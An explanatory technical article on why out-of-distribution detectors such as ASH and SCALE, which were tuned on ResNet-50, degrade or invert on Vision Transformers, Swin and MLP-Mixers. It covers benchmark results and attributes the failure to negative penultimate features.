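# Why out-of-distribution detectors become less reliable on Vision Transformers, Swin Transformers and MLP-Mixers than on convolutional networks

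## What detectors read from a classifier, and how the architectures differ

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list. A network trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard research dataset of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. It assigns one of them even to a picture of a handwritten digit, which belongs to none. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying such pictures. A detector computes a number from the classifier's output, or from values inside the network, and flags the picture when the number is too low.

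Researchers developed many of the best-known detectors on convolutional networks, especially ResNet-50, which dates from 2015. Vision Transformers, Swin Transformers and MLP-Mixers followed in 2020 and 2021. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that some methods with state-of-the-art results on established benchmarks did no better than random guessing on transformer-based models.

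That observation has two possible explanations. Certain detectors may depend on a property of ResNet-50's internal values that the newer networks lack, or the newer networks may represent out-of-distribution images so much like in-distribution ones that any detector would struggle. One detector's failure doesn't show which explanation is right, because another detector may separate the same images on the same network. To distinguish them, we need to know what each detector computes and what inputs each network provides for that computation.

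### The task and its two measures

An in-distribution (ID) image comes from the same kind of data as the classifier's training set and shows one of its classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image shows something that belongs to none of those classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore a hard ID image for a network trained to recognize dogs. A sharp photograph of a plant species is OOD if that species isn't one of the network's classes.

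Post-hoc detectors use a trained classifier without retraining the whole network. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier on ID data, freeze its weights, feed it OOD images, and find a score that differs between ID and OOD images. By convention, a high score means ID, so the detector accepts images that score above a threshold and flags the rest.

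Most papers report FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. A lower FPR95 is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance.

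Suppose a detector gives 20 ID images the scores 2 and every whole number from 5 to 23, and gives five OOD images the scores 1, 3, 4, 7.5 and 12.5. Accepting 95% of the ID images, or 19 of the 20, puts the threshold just below 5. Two of the five OOD images, those at 7.5 and 12.5, also score above it, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of the 100 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. All 20 ID images score higher than the OOD image at 1, 19 score higher than each of those at 3 and 4, 16 score higher than the one at 7.5, and 11 score higher than the one at 12.5. That makes 85 pairs, so AUROC is 85%.

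A few low-scoring ID images can worsen FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the two lowest ID scores fall from 2 and 5 to 0.2 and 0.5, the threshold has to drop below 0.5 and all five OOD images pass. FPR95 then rises from 40% to 100%, while AUROC falls only from 85% to 81%.

AUROC can also fall below 50%. If the ID scores stay the same but the five OOD images score 17.5, 19.5, 20.5, 21.5 and 22.5, the ID image scores higher in only 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16 of the 100 pairs. The resulting AUROC of 16% is worse than a coin toss, yet the two groups are well separated, because multiplying every score by −1 raises AUROC to 84%. A user with no OOD images to check against would not know to do that, so in practice the detector has failed. But a result far below 50% points to a fault in the scoring rule and is poor evidence that the network has mixed the two groups together.

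### Scores from the logits

A typical classifier has two parts. The backbone, which contains nearly all the layers, converts the image into one vector $z$, the penultimate features. A final linear layer multiplies $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$ to produce the logits $\ell = Wz + b$, with one logit $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_C$ for each of the $C$ classes. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, so the results add up to 1 like probabilities.

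The simplest detectors use nothing else. Zhao and colleagues give the three standard scores as

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_i \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = \max_i \ell_i, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j}.$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's stated confidence in its top class. Maximum logit is the top class's raw score. The energy score adds up the evidence for all classes. (Strictly, energy is the negative of this quantity, and papers flip the sign so that ID images score higher.)

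MSP depends only on the differences between logits. If a three-class network outputs the logits 2, 0, 0 for one image and 12, 10, 10 for another, MSP is 0.79 for both, whereas maximum logit rises from 2 to 12 and energy from 2.24 to 12.24. Energy usually stays close to maximum logit, and with 1,000 classes it exceeds it by at most log 1,000, about 6.9. The overall level of the logits is useful for detection on ResNet-50, for which Djurisic and colleagues list an average FPR95 over four OOD datasets of 66.95% with MSP and 58.41% with energy. Both detectors still accept more than half of the OOD images.

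### Changing the features before scoring

Feature shaping produced much larger gains on ResNet-50. It clips, prunes or rescales the penultimate features, then computes an ordinary score, usually energy, from the altered vector. For one image's feature vector, $P_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of the values, $Q$ is the sum of all the values, and $Q_p$ is the sum of the values above $P_p$.

- ReAct clips high values at a ceiling $t$, a percentile of the features of ID training images: $\tilde z_i = \min(z_i, t)$.
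- ASH-P prunes low values to zero and leaves the others alone: $\tilde z_i = z_i$ if $z_i > P_p$, otherwise 0.
- ASH-B prunes in the same way and sets all $n$ surviving values to one constant: $\tilde z_i = Q/n$ if $z_i > P_p$, otherwise 0.
- ASH-S prunes and then multiplies the survivors by a factor that depends on the image: $\tilde z_i = z_i\, e^{r}$ if $z_i > P_p$, otherwise 0, where $r = Q/Q_p$.
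- SCALE applies the multiplier of ASH-S to every feature and prunes nothing: $\tilde z_i = z_i\, e^{r}$.

The three ASH variants come from Djurisic and colleagues, and SCALE comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*. An invented vector of five features that sum to 10 shows how the methods differ. Pruning the lowest 60% leaves two values, 5 and 3, so $r = 10/8 = 1.25$ and the multiplier $e^{r}$ is about 3.5.

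| Shaping | Resulting features |
|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 |
| ReAct with t = 4 | 4, 3, 1, 1, 0 |
| ASH-P | 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| ASH-B | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| ASH-S | 17.5, 10.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| SCALE | 17.5, 10.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0 |

ReAct and ASH seem to make opposite changes, since ReAct caps the highest feature values and ASH deletes the low ones. The argument for ReAct is that OOD images often produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits. Djurisic and colleagues justified ASH mainly by its results. Over the same four OOD datasets, the energy score on ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 58.41%, which fell to 31.43% with ReAct, 50.32% with ASH-P, 22.73% with ASH-B and 22.80% with ASH-S. The best ASH-S setting pruned 90% of the features.

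Xu and colleagues attributed the success of ASH-S to the multiplier. In a flatter vector with the same sum, such as 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, the top two values make up only 5.5 of the 10, so $r$ is 1.82 and the multiplier is about 6.2 instead of 3.5. Xu and colleagues found that ResNet-50's features for ID images are, on average, more like this flatter vector, while OOD images concentrate more of their total in the top values. Scaling therefore raises the energy of ID images more. Pruning has the opposite effect in their analysis, because it removes a larger share of the total from ID images, and they concluded that ASH-S works in spite of its pruning. SCALE also hardly affects the predicted class, because multiplying all features by one positive number leaves the order of the logits unchanged, apart from the effect of the bias. By contrast, ReAct's clipping lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy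 from 76.13% to 73.75%.

Xu and colleagues based their argument on features that cannot be negative. For such features, $Q_p$ never exceeds $Q$ and $r$ is at least 1, but neither is guaranteed when the sums include negative values.

### Distances between features

Another family of detectors ignores the logits and measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors of many training images and measures the distance from a new image's feature vector to the closest, or k-th closest, of them. The Mahalanobis detector stores only the average feature vector of each class and the covariance of features within classes. It measures the distance to the nearest class average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. Both detectors classify an image as OOD when the distance is large.

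Neither rule requires positive features, but both depend on the geometry of the feature space, and ResNet-50 is not well suited to both of them. Djurisic and colleagues list an FPR95 of 87.43% for the Mahalanobis detector on that network, far worse than plain energy. Even on a single architecture, no detector is best in every case.

### From pixels to features in four networks

ResNet-50 is a stack of convolutions. A convolution computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of the layer's input and applies the same weights at every position. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a design in which a 224-by-224-pixel image passes through a layer with 7-by-7 filters and a pooling step, then through 16 blocks of three convolutions each. Across these blocks, the grid of positions shrinks from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7, while the number of channels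 (values per position) grows to 2,048. Each block adds its input to its output, a shortcut that makes deep networks easier to train. Information spreads across the image gradually, as each layer widens the region of pixels that can influence a given value.

The Vision Transformer (ViT) mixes information across the whole image from its first layer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and treated them as a language model treats words. In ViT-B/16 the patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224 image yields 196 of them. A linear layer converts each patch into a token, a vector of 768 values, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. One extra token, the class token, collects information for the classification.

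Twelve layers of self-attention follow. In each layer, learned linear maps give each token a query, a key and a value. Each token is then updated with a mixture of all the tokens' values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys, so the weights change with the image. After each attention step, a small two-layer network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Convolutions have the two-dimensional neighbourhood structure of images built in, whereas ViT has to learn most of it from data.

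Global attention takes much more computation when patches are small, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. The *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels. For a 224-by-224 image, this gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens, and global attention would need almost 10 million pairs per layer. Swin instead computes attention inside windows of 7 by 7 tokens, which cuts the count to about 154,000. If the windows were fixed, tokens in different windows couldn't exchange information within a stage, so every second layer shifts the grid of windows by three tokens, and the new windows span the old borders. Between stages, Swin merges each group of 2-by-2 neighbouring tokens into one, and the grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7, as in ResNet-50. A single window then covers the whole grid, so Swin has global attention in its last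 stage.

MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) uses no attention. It arranges the patches in a table with one row per patch and one column per channel, 196 by 768 in the B/16 version. A token-mixing MLP takes one column at a time and combines that channel's values from all patches, and then a channel-mixing MLP takes one row at a time and combines the channels within that patch. Every Mixer layer therefore spans the whole image, as in ViT, but the weights it uses to combine patches are fixed after training, whereas attention computes new ones for each image. Tolstikhin and colleagues noted that their design is formally a very unusual convolutional network with filters as large as the image, so the border between the families is less sharp than their names suggest.

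The published networks also differ in how they were trained. He and colleagues trained ResNet with random crops, flips and colour changes. Liu and colleagues trained Swin for 300 epochs with much heavier augmentation, including blending two images and erasing random patches. ViT is often pretrained on 14 million or even 300 million images before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. Comparing two downloaded checkpoints (sets of trained weights) therefore compares training as well as architecture.

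### The last steps before the linear layer

The operations just before the final linear layer most directly affect a detector that works on penultimate features. ResNet-50 differs in these operations from Vision Transformers, Swin Transformers and MLP-Mixers.

Each block of ResNet-50 ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and He and colleagues placed this ReLU after the addition of the shortcut. The reference implementation, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, follows the same order. After the last block, it averages each feature over the 49 positions of the final 7-by-7 grid and passes the averages to the linear layer. Because the ReLU leaves no negative values to average, all 2,048 features are zero or positive for any image, and a feature is exactly zero only when the ReLU has set it to zero at all 49 positions.

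ViT, Swin and Mixer end with layer normalisation instead. For a vector $x$ of $D$ values with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x)_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i - m}{s} + \beta_i,$$

where the gains $g_i$ and biases $\beta_i$ are learned and are the same for all images. Before gain and bias, the values sum to zero, so some of them must be negative unless all are equal. The centred and rescaled vector also has a fixed Euclidean length, $\sqrt{D}$, or about 27.7 for 768 values. The learned biases could in principle lift every feature above zero, but nothing in the architecture makes them do so.

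The architectures differ in what happens between the last normalisation and the linear layer. ViT normalises the class token and passes it directly to the linear layer, making no further use of the 196 patch tokens. Swin has no class token. Liu and colleagues averaged over the final grid instead and found this equally accurate, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.swin_transformer* shows a layer normalisation at each position before the average. The Mixer code printed by Tolstikhin and colleagues also normalises each patch before averaging over patches. Gain and bias aside, averaging keeps the sum of the vector's values at zero but can shorten the vector, because values partly cancel where the patches differ. The vector's length before gain and bias is therefore constant in ViT but varies in Swin and Mixer.

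A convolutional network need not have a final ReLU. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which was built entirely from standard convolutional modules to compete with Swin and has no final ReLU. PyTorch's implementation averages the features over positions, applies layer normalisation and passes the result straight to the linear layer.

| Network | How information crosses the image | Steps after the last block's additions | Negative features possible |
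|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | ReLU, average over positions | No |
| ViT-B/16 | Global self-attention | Layer normalisation of the class token | Yes |
| Swin | Attention in shifted windows | Layer normalisation, average over positions | Yes |
| MLP-Mixer | Token-mixing MLPs | Layer normalisation, average over patches | Yes |
| ConvNeXt | Convolution | Average over positions, layer normalisation | Yes |

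ConvNeXt is a useful test case because it has negative features but uses convolutions instead of attention. If a detector fails on ViT and Swin because of attention, it should still work on ConvNeXt, but if negative features are the cause, it should fail there too. Other convolutional networks also have negative features. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten of the most accurate ImageNet models and finds that only two, a ResNet and a RegNet, have features without negative values. Five of the other eight are convolutional (three ConvNeXts and two EfficientNets).

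### The OpenOOD benchmark

Many comparisons between detectors use OpenOOD, a public benchmark that fixes the datasets, the evaluation code and a set of pretrained classifiers. It sorts OOD images into near and far sets by how closely their content resembles the ID classes. With ImageNet-1k as the ID data, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). For the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets include handwritten digits and house numbers.

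The ReAct and ASH papers used an older collection for ImageNet, made up of iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places365. Scores on this collection are not interchangeable with scores on OpenOOD's sets. ASH-S on ResNet-50 has an FPR95 of 22.80% on the older collection, while Guglielmo and Masana measured 35.05% for the same detector and network on OpenOOD's sets.

OpenOOD's four main set-ups pair ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, and CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet with ResNet-18s. All of these networks have a ReLU just before the final average, so a detector could top all four leaderboards without being tested on negative features.

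## Twelve detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers

ASH's designers reported its ImageNet results on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2. Zhao and colleagues tested the three versions of ASH and seven other existing detectors on newer architectures. Earlier papers had tried some of these detectors on one or two transformers, but this comparison was the first to measure the loss in performance across a range of methods and networks.

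The eight classifiers, all trained to recognise the ImageNet-1k classes, were ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and two sizes each of Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16), Swin Transformer (Swin-S and Swin-B) and MLP-Mixer (Mixer-B and Mixer-L), with the smaller listed first. The OOD images came from eight datasets. Four were the older ImageNet collection from the ReAct and ASH papers. The others were Species (more photographs of living things), OpenImage-O, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and ImageNet-O, which contains images selected because a ResNet-50 confidently mistook them for ImageNet classes. The ImageNet averages below cover all eight sets unless stated otherwise, so they are higher than the four-set figures for the same detectors.

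The twelve detectors included softmax confidence (MSP), energy, ReAct and the three ASH variants. BFAct is a smoother version of ReAct's ceiling, and VRA-P caps high feature values and sets low ones to zero. ODIN rescales the logits before softmax, and Zhao and colleagues found it equivalent to maximum logit at the settings used here. DICE edits the final linear layer rather than the features. For each class, it keeps the weights that contribute most on training images and sets the rest to zero. The last two detectors were versions of the paper's new method.

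Zhao and colleagues kept the settings from each detector's original paper, which had usually been chosen to do well on existing benchmarks. ASH-S pruned 90% of the features on every ImageNet network, and they set ReAct's ceiling at the 90th percentile of the training features. A user applying a published detector to a newer network would do roughly the same, but the results don't show whether better settings would have helped.

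### Softmax against feature shaping

Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in per cent.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-S | Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (MSP) | 69.30 / 76.26 | 69.84 / 77.40 | 65.12 / 80.89 | 70.66 / 80.31 |
| Energy | 60.97 / 81.01 | 73.96 / 67.65 | 66.56 / 75.95 | 87.86 / 78.42 |
| ReAct | 42.29 / 86.54 | 73.82 / 76.86 | 58.07 / 85.10 | 90.13 / 77.18 |
| DICE | 45.32 / 83.64 | 89.68 / 71.32 | 78.84 / 49.06 | 57.12 / 80.60 |
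| ASH-S | 34.70 / 90.25 | 99.48 / 18.52 | 99.20 / 18.26 | 97.61 / 33.91 |

ASH-S was the best of the twelve detectors on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-B/16, where it flagged only about one OOD image in 200. Handwritten digits look nothing like ImageNet photographs, yet ASH-S accepted all of them as in-distribution on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.01% on ResNet-50.

Softmax's FPR95 stayed between 65% and 73% on all eight networks, which made it the worst detector on ResNet-50 and one of the better ones on ViT-B/16. Softmax uses the same features as ASH-S, passed through the same linear layer, so it should have deteriorated too if the newer networks' features no longer separated OOD images from ID images. Most of ASH-S's deterioration must therefore come from the method itself.

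ImageNet-O complicates the comparison a little, because its images were selected to fool a ResNet-50. Softmax on ResNet-50 accepted all of them and had an AUROC of 28.64%, against 65.84% on Mixer-B. Without ImageNet-O, softmax's average AUROC would be 83.1% on ResNet-50 and 82.4% on Mixer-B, so Mixer-B would lose its small advantage but the two networks would remain about equal.

A more serious reservation is that softmax is a weak detector on every network. A network could lose information that a better detector needs without making softmax noticeably worse. The best of the twelve detectors reached an FPR95 of 34.70% on ResNet-50 and 43.59% on MobileNetV2, but none got below 57.12% on any of the other six networks. OOD images may be harder to separate on those six, or it may only be that nobody had yet designed a good detector for them. The comparison can't show which, partly because it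 included no detector based on distances between features.

The drop in performance was also uneven. ReAct lowered FPR95 on Swin-S to 58.07%, from 66.56% with the energy score, so clipping can work on a transformer. DICE did badly on ViT-B/16 but had the best FPR95 of the twelve on Mixer-B. ASH-B had an AUROC of 21.73% on Mixer-B and 83.15% on Mixer-L, two sizes of the same design. Zhao and colleagues found that the shaping methods that were strongest on convolutional networks tended to be the weakest elsewhere, but the type of architecture is still a poor guide to whether a given detector will work.

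Energy's FPR95 on Mixer-B is 87.86%, far worse than on ResNet-50, but its AUROC of 78.42% is only slightly lower. On the handwritten digits, energy accepted 99.58% of the images with an AUROC of 86.91%, while ODIN, computed from the same logits, accepted 28.33%. A modest change in how a detector combines the logits can therefore greatly change FPR95 on the same network.

### What an AUROC of 18.52% means

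ASH-S had an AUROC of 18.52% on ViT-B/16, which means it gave the OOD image the higher score in more than four out of five ID-OOD pairs. Reversing its ranking would have produced an AUROC of 81.48%, better than the 77.40% of softmax on the same network.

The inversion was strongest on iNaturalist, the plant photographs, where ASH-S had an AUROC of 97.87% on ResNet-50 and 6.71% on ViT-B/16. Reversing the ViT-B/16 score would give an AUROC of 93.29%, so ASH-S still distinguished plants from ImageNet photographs very well, but in the wrong direction. This happens because of how pruning and scaling treat negative features.

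The same reversal would have beaten softmax's AUROC on five of the six networks without convolutions. Mixer-B is the exception:

| Network | ASH-S | ASH-S reversed | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 18.52 | 81.48 | 77.40 |
| ViT-L/16 | 18.61 | 81.39 | 78.40 |
| Swin-S | 18.26 | 81.74 | 80.89 |
| Swin-B | 19.27 | 80.73 | 77.26 |
| Mixer-B | 33.91 | 66.09 | 80.31 |
| Mixer-L | 19.29 | 80.71 | 79.93 |

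On Mixer-B, the ranking was almost perfectly inverted for handwritten digits (1.80%) and close to chance for ImageNet-O (50.19%), so flipping the sign of the score would have helped on the digits but not on ImageNet-O.

These reversed figures help with diagnosis but don't provide a usable detector, because a user could not know beforehand which networks need the reversal. On ResNet-50, it would have lowered the result from 90.25% to 9.75%. The reversed score's FPR95 also can't be calculated from the published numbers, because it depends on the ID images at the other end of the ranking.

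### Other measurements of the same loss

Two papers from 2023 had already reported that clipping or masking did worse on a Vision Transformer. Both used the four older OOD sets. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) reports that on ResNet-50, ReAct reduced energy's FPR95 from 57.7% to 32.2%, and DICE reduced it to 36.6%. On ViT-B/16, FPR95 was 67.4% for energy, 68.0% for ReAct and 92.6% for DICE. The paper also reports that clipping helped its own detector on convolutional networks but hurt it on transformers.

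*Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the larger dataset ImageNet-21k. Energy had an FPR95 of 30.09%, ReAct 30.72% and DICE 87.17%. In both papers, DICE fails on this architecture and ReAct does not improve FPR95. Their results for plain energy differ by 37 percentage points, although the architecture, the detector and the four OOD datasets were the same. The most likely reason is that the two checkpoints were trained differently.

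ReAct can also perform badly on convolutional networks. *ViM* (2022), which introduced the detector of that name, reports an FPR95 for ReAct of 98.96% on RepVGG, a convolutional network, and 31.36% on a Swin Transformer. Dadalto and colleagues found that ReAct raised FPR95 from 71.0% to 81.9% on BiT-S-101, a variant of ResNet. From these results alone, one might conclude that ReAct's clipping works better on transformers than on convolutional networks.

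ASH also failed in later tests with other images and settings. Guglielmo and Masana used OpenOOD's image sets and chose the best settings for each detector, but ASH-S on ViT-B/16 still had an FPR95 of 98.71% and an AUROC of 22.68%, so poor tuning does not explain the result. ASH-S did about as badly on ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional, with an FPR95 of 99.67% and an AUROC of 26.86%.

For Swin-T, a smaller Swin Transformer, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists an average FPR95 of 57.92% with softmax, 85.42% with SCALE and 94.84% with ASH. ASH's AUROC was 45.37%, close to chance, so the method can fail without inverting the ranking of in-distribution and OOD images. GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities alone, had an FPR95 of 45.00% on the same network and images, so Swin-T probably does not make OOD images nearly impossible to detect.

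*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the paper behind the current version of the OpenOOD benchmark, reports that ASH and ReAct were the two best detectors on ResNet-50 but performed much worse on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. This surprised the benchmark's makers because the two transformers classified ImageNet more accurately than ResNet-50 (81.14% and 81.59% against 76.18%), and more accurate classifiers often detect OOD images better. They suspected that most post-hoc methods had been tailored to convolutional networks. By August 2025, *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) described the weakness of activation shaping on Vision Transformers as already known.

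### The results on CIFAR

Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the ID data. They tested a convolutional DenseNet-101, a pretrained ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR, and Mixer-Nano, a small MLP-Mixer trained on CIFAR from scratch. Each figure is an average over eight OOD sets, again with FPR95 first and AUROC second.

| ID data and detector | DenseNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-Nano |
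|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, energy | 31.72 / 93.51 | 12.40 / 97.22 | 63.95 / 82.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ASH-S | 23.93 / 94.41 | 39.93 / 91.06 | 82.57 / 68.02 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 70.80 / 80.22 | 51.93 / 88.82 | 79.90 / 75.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ASH-S | 52.41 / 84.65 | 60.44 / 84.25 | 89.39 / 59.63 |

With the plain energy score, the Vision Transformer detected OOD images much better than the convolutional network on both datasets, while the Mixer did worse than the convolutional network on both. These results can't be used to rank the architectures, because the ViT was pretrained on other images before CIFAR and the Mixer was not. But the ViT result still shows that a Vision Transformer doesn't necessarily represent OOD images less distinctly than a convolutional network does.

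On CIFAR-100, ASH-S still did worse than energy on the ViT, but its ranking was no longer inverted. Its AUROC was 84.25%, compared with 18.52% on ImageNet, although it pruned 90% of the features in both cases. The inversion therefore depends on the trained weights or the data as well as on the combination of ViT-B/16 and ASH-S.

VRA-P changed even more, from an FPR95 of 98.39% on the ImageNet ViT to 13.73% on the CIFAR-10 ViT. Its settings may explain part of the difference. For ImageNet, VRA-P set features below 0.5 to zero and capped the rest at 1.0, regardless of the network's usual range of values. For CIFAR, it took these limits from percentiles of the training features.

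Feature shaping generally did poorly on CIFAR. On CIFAR-10, no shaping method matched energy's average FPR95 of 36.02% over the three networks. Even on the convolutional DenseNet, ReAct raised FPR95 from 31.72% to 82.00%. The 82.00% figure is somewhat suspect, because Sun and colleagues found that ReAct lowered FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet from 28.28% to 23.47% over six OOD sets. The clipping threshold may explain the difference.

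### A shaping function fitted to each network

The paper's new method replaces hand-made rules, such as capping high values, with a function calculated from the network's features. It starts from the maximum logit. Apart from the bias, this is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight for the top class: $\ell^{\max} = \sum_i w_i z_i$.

Zhao and colleagues took the range of feature values on the ID training images, leaving out the lowest and highest 0.1%, and divided it into $K = 100$ intervals of equal width. For one image, the contribution of interval $k$, which runs from $a_k$ to $b_k$, is

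$$I_k(z) = \sum_{i:\; a_k \le z_i < b_k} w_i z_i .$$

The contributions of all intervals add up to the maximum logit, apart from the few values outside the range. Shaping multiplies every feature in interval $k$ by a weight $\theta_k$, which changes the maximum logit to $\sum_k \theta_k I_k(z)$. ReAct fits this scheme approximately, with weights of 1 below its ceiling and progressively smaller weights above it.

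The best weights maximize how much higher the shaped maximum logit is, on average, for ID images than for OOD images. The length of the vector $\theta$ must be fixed at $\sqrt{K}$, because otherwise scaling up all the weights would widen the difference without limit but not improve detection.

Solving that problem exactly requires OOD images. The method avoids them by dropping the OOD term. The argument is that OOD images resembling the training data should have average contributions that point in nearly the same direction as those of ID images, while very different OOD images should have small contributions. In either case, little of the OOD average points in a direction of its own. What remains is to maximise the average shaped logit of ID images, and the solution is a vector parallel to their average contributions:

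$$\theta^{*} = \sqrt{K}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[I(z)]}{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[I(z)] \rVert}.$$

Suppose there are only three intervals and the average contributions of ID images are −1, 2 and 2. This vector has length 3, so the weights are about −0.58, 1.15 and 1.15. An ID image with exactly these contributions and an OOD image with contributions 1, 1 and 1 both have a maximum logit of 3. After shaping, the ID image scores 5.2 and the OOD image scores 1.7.

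As in this example, low features on ResNet-50 can have negative weights. Features below about 0.5 are often multiplied by negative weights for the top class, and this tendency is stronger for ID images than for OOD images. The fitted function therefore flips the sign of low features, whereas VRA-P and ASH set them to zero. Flipping the sign raises the maximum logit more for ID images.

Zhao and colleagues checked the shortcut on ResNet-50 by solving the full problem with real OOD images. The AUROC differed by less than half a percentage point on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, ImageNet-O, the AUROC was 70.19% with real OOD images and 59.33% with the shortcut. The derivation assumes that shaping leaves the top class unchanged, which held for 93.2% of sampled training images on ResNet-50 and 98.9% on ViT-B/16.

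Averaged over all eight ImageNet classifiers, the maximum-logit version of the new method had the best results of the twelve detectors, with an FPR95 of 65.53% and an AUROC of 83.23%, compared with 69.90% and 78.48% for softmax. But its lead in FPR95 came from the two convolutional networks. Over the other six, its FPR95 averaged 71.5%, worse than softmax's 69.5%. Its AUROC on those six was better, at 81.9% against 79.0%, but softmax was ahead on both measures on both Mixers. The new method avoids the collapse of ASH-S, but its results on the newer networks are still far worse than those that shaping achieves on ResNet-50.

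By design, the function treats equal feature values alike, regardless of which features they belong to or what else is in the vector. It therefore cannot represent ASH, which chooses its threshold and multiplier from the whole vector. Zhao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their framework.

A more flexible function of the same kind did only slightly better. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used the same eight-set benchmark to test a piecewise linear function with seven adjustable parameters, tuned on ImageNet images and random noise. The function had an FPR95 of 35.82% on ResNet-50, 67.73% on ViT-B/16 and 66.67% on ViT-L/16. Its FPR95 was 2 percentage points lower on ViT-B/16 and 4 points lower on ViT-L/16 than that of softmax, which needs no tuning.

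## Negative activations and the failure of pruning and scaling

Guglielmo and Masana traced the failure of ASH-S and SCALE to the multiplier in both methods, which depends on a ratio that loses its meaning when features can be negative. But their measurements also show that the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because ASH-P prunes features without multiplying them and fails just as badly as ASH-S.

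### The ratio behind the multiplier

The multiplier is $e^r$. With $P_p$ again standing for the $p$-th percentile of an image's $D$ features,

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i, \qquad Q_p = \sum_{i:\; z_i > P_p} z_i, \qquad r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}.$$

If no feature is negative, $Q_p$ leaves out only zeros and positive values, so $r$ is at least 1 and the multiplier at least 2.7. A higher $p$ leaves out more values, which lowers $Q_p$ and raises $r$. For the features (4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), keeping the top two gives $Q = 8$, $Q_p = 6$ and $r = 1.33$, so the multiplier is about 3.8.

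With (4, 2, 1, −1, −1, −1, −2, −3), the top two values are the same as before and $Q_p$ is still 6, but $Q$ is −1. That makes $r$ −0.17 and the multiplier about 0.85, so SCALE shrinks features it is supposed to amplify. $r$ also no longer rises steadily with $p$. It is −0.5 when only the lowest value is left out, −0.14 when only the three positive values remain, and −0.25 when only the 4 remains.

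ASH-B doesn't use $r$, but it has a related problem because it sets each of the $n$ surviving features to $Q/n$. Djurisic and colleagues described this constant as positive, but in the second vector it is −0.5, so the two strongest positive features both become negative. The sign of $Q$ could therefore decide whether ASH-B works on a given network, which may be why its results differed so much between the two sizes of MLP-Mixer.

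### Why the ratio separates images on ResNet-50

Xu and colleagues justified SCALE with a simple statistical model. They assumed that the values entering the final ReLU follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that these two numbers differ between ID and OOD images. The ReLU then sets the negative part of the curve to zero, which gives a rectified Gaussian. They proved that if

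$$\frac{\mu^{\text{ID}}}{\sigma^{\text{ID}}} > \frac{\mu^{\text{OOD}}}{\sigma^{\text{OOD}}},$$

there is a range of percentiles for which $r$ is higher for ID images than for OOD images.

$r$ rises with the mean $\mu$ because more features are above zero and the total is spread over more of them. If $\mu$ is zero, half the features are positive, and keeping the top 10% gives an $r$ of about 2.3. If $\mu$ is one standard deviation below zero, only 16% are positive, so the top 10% hold most of the total and $r$ is about 1.1.

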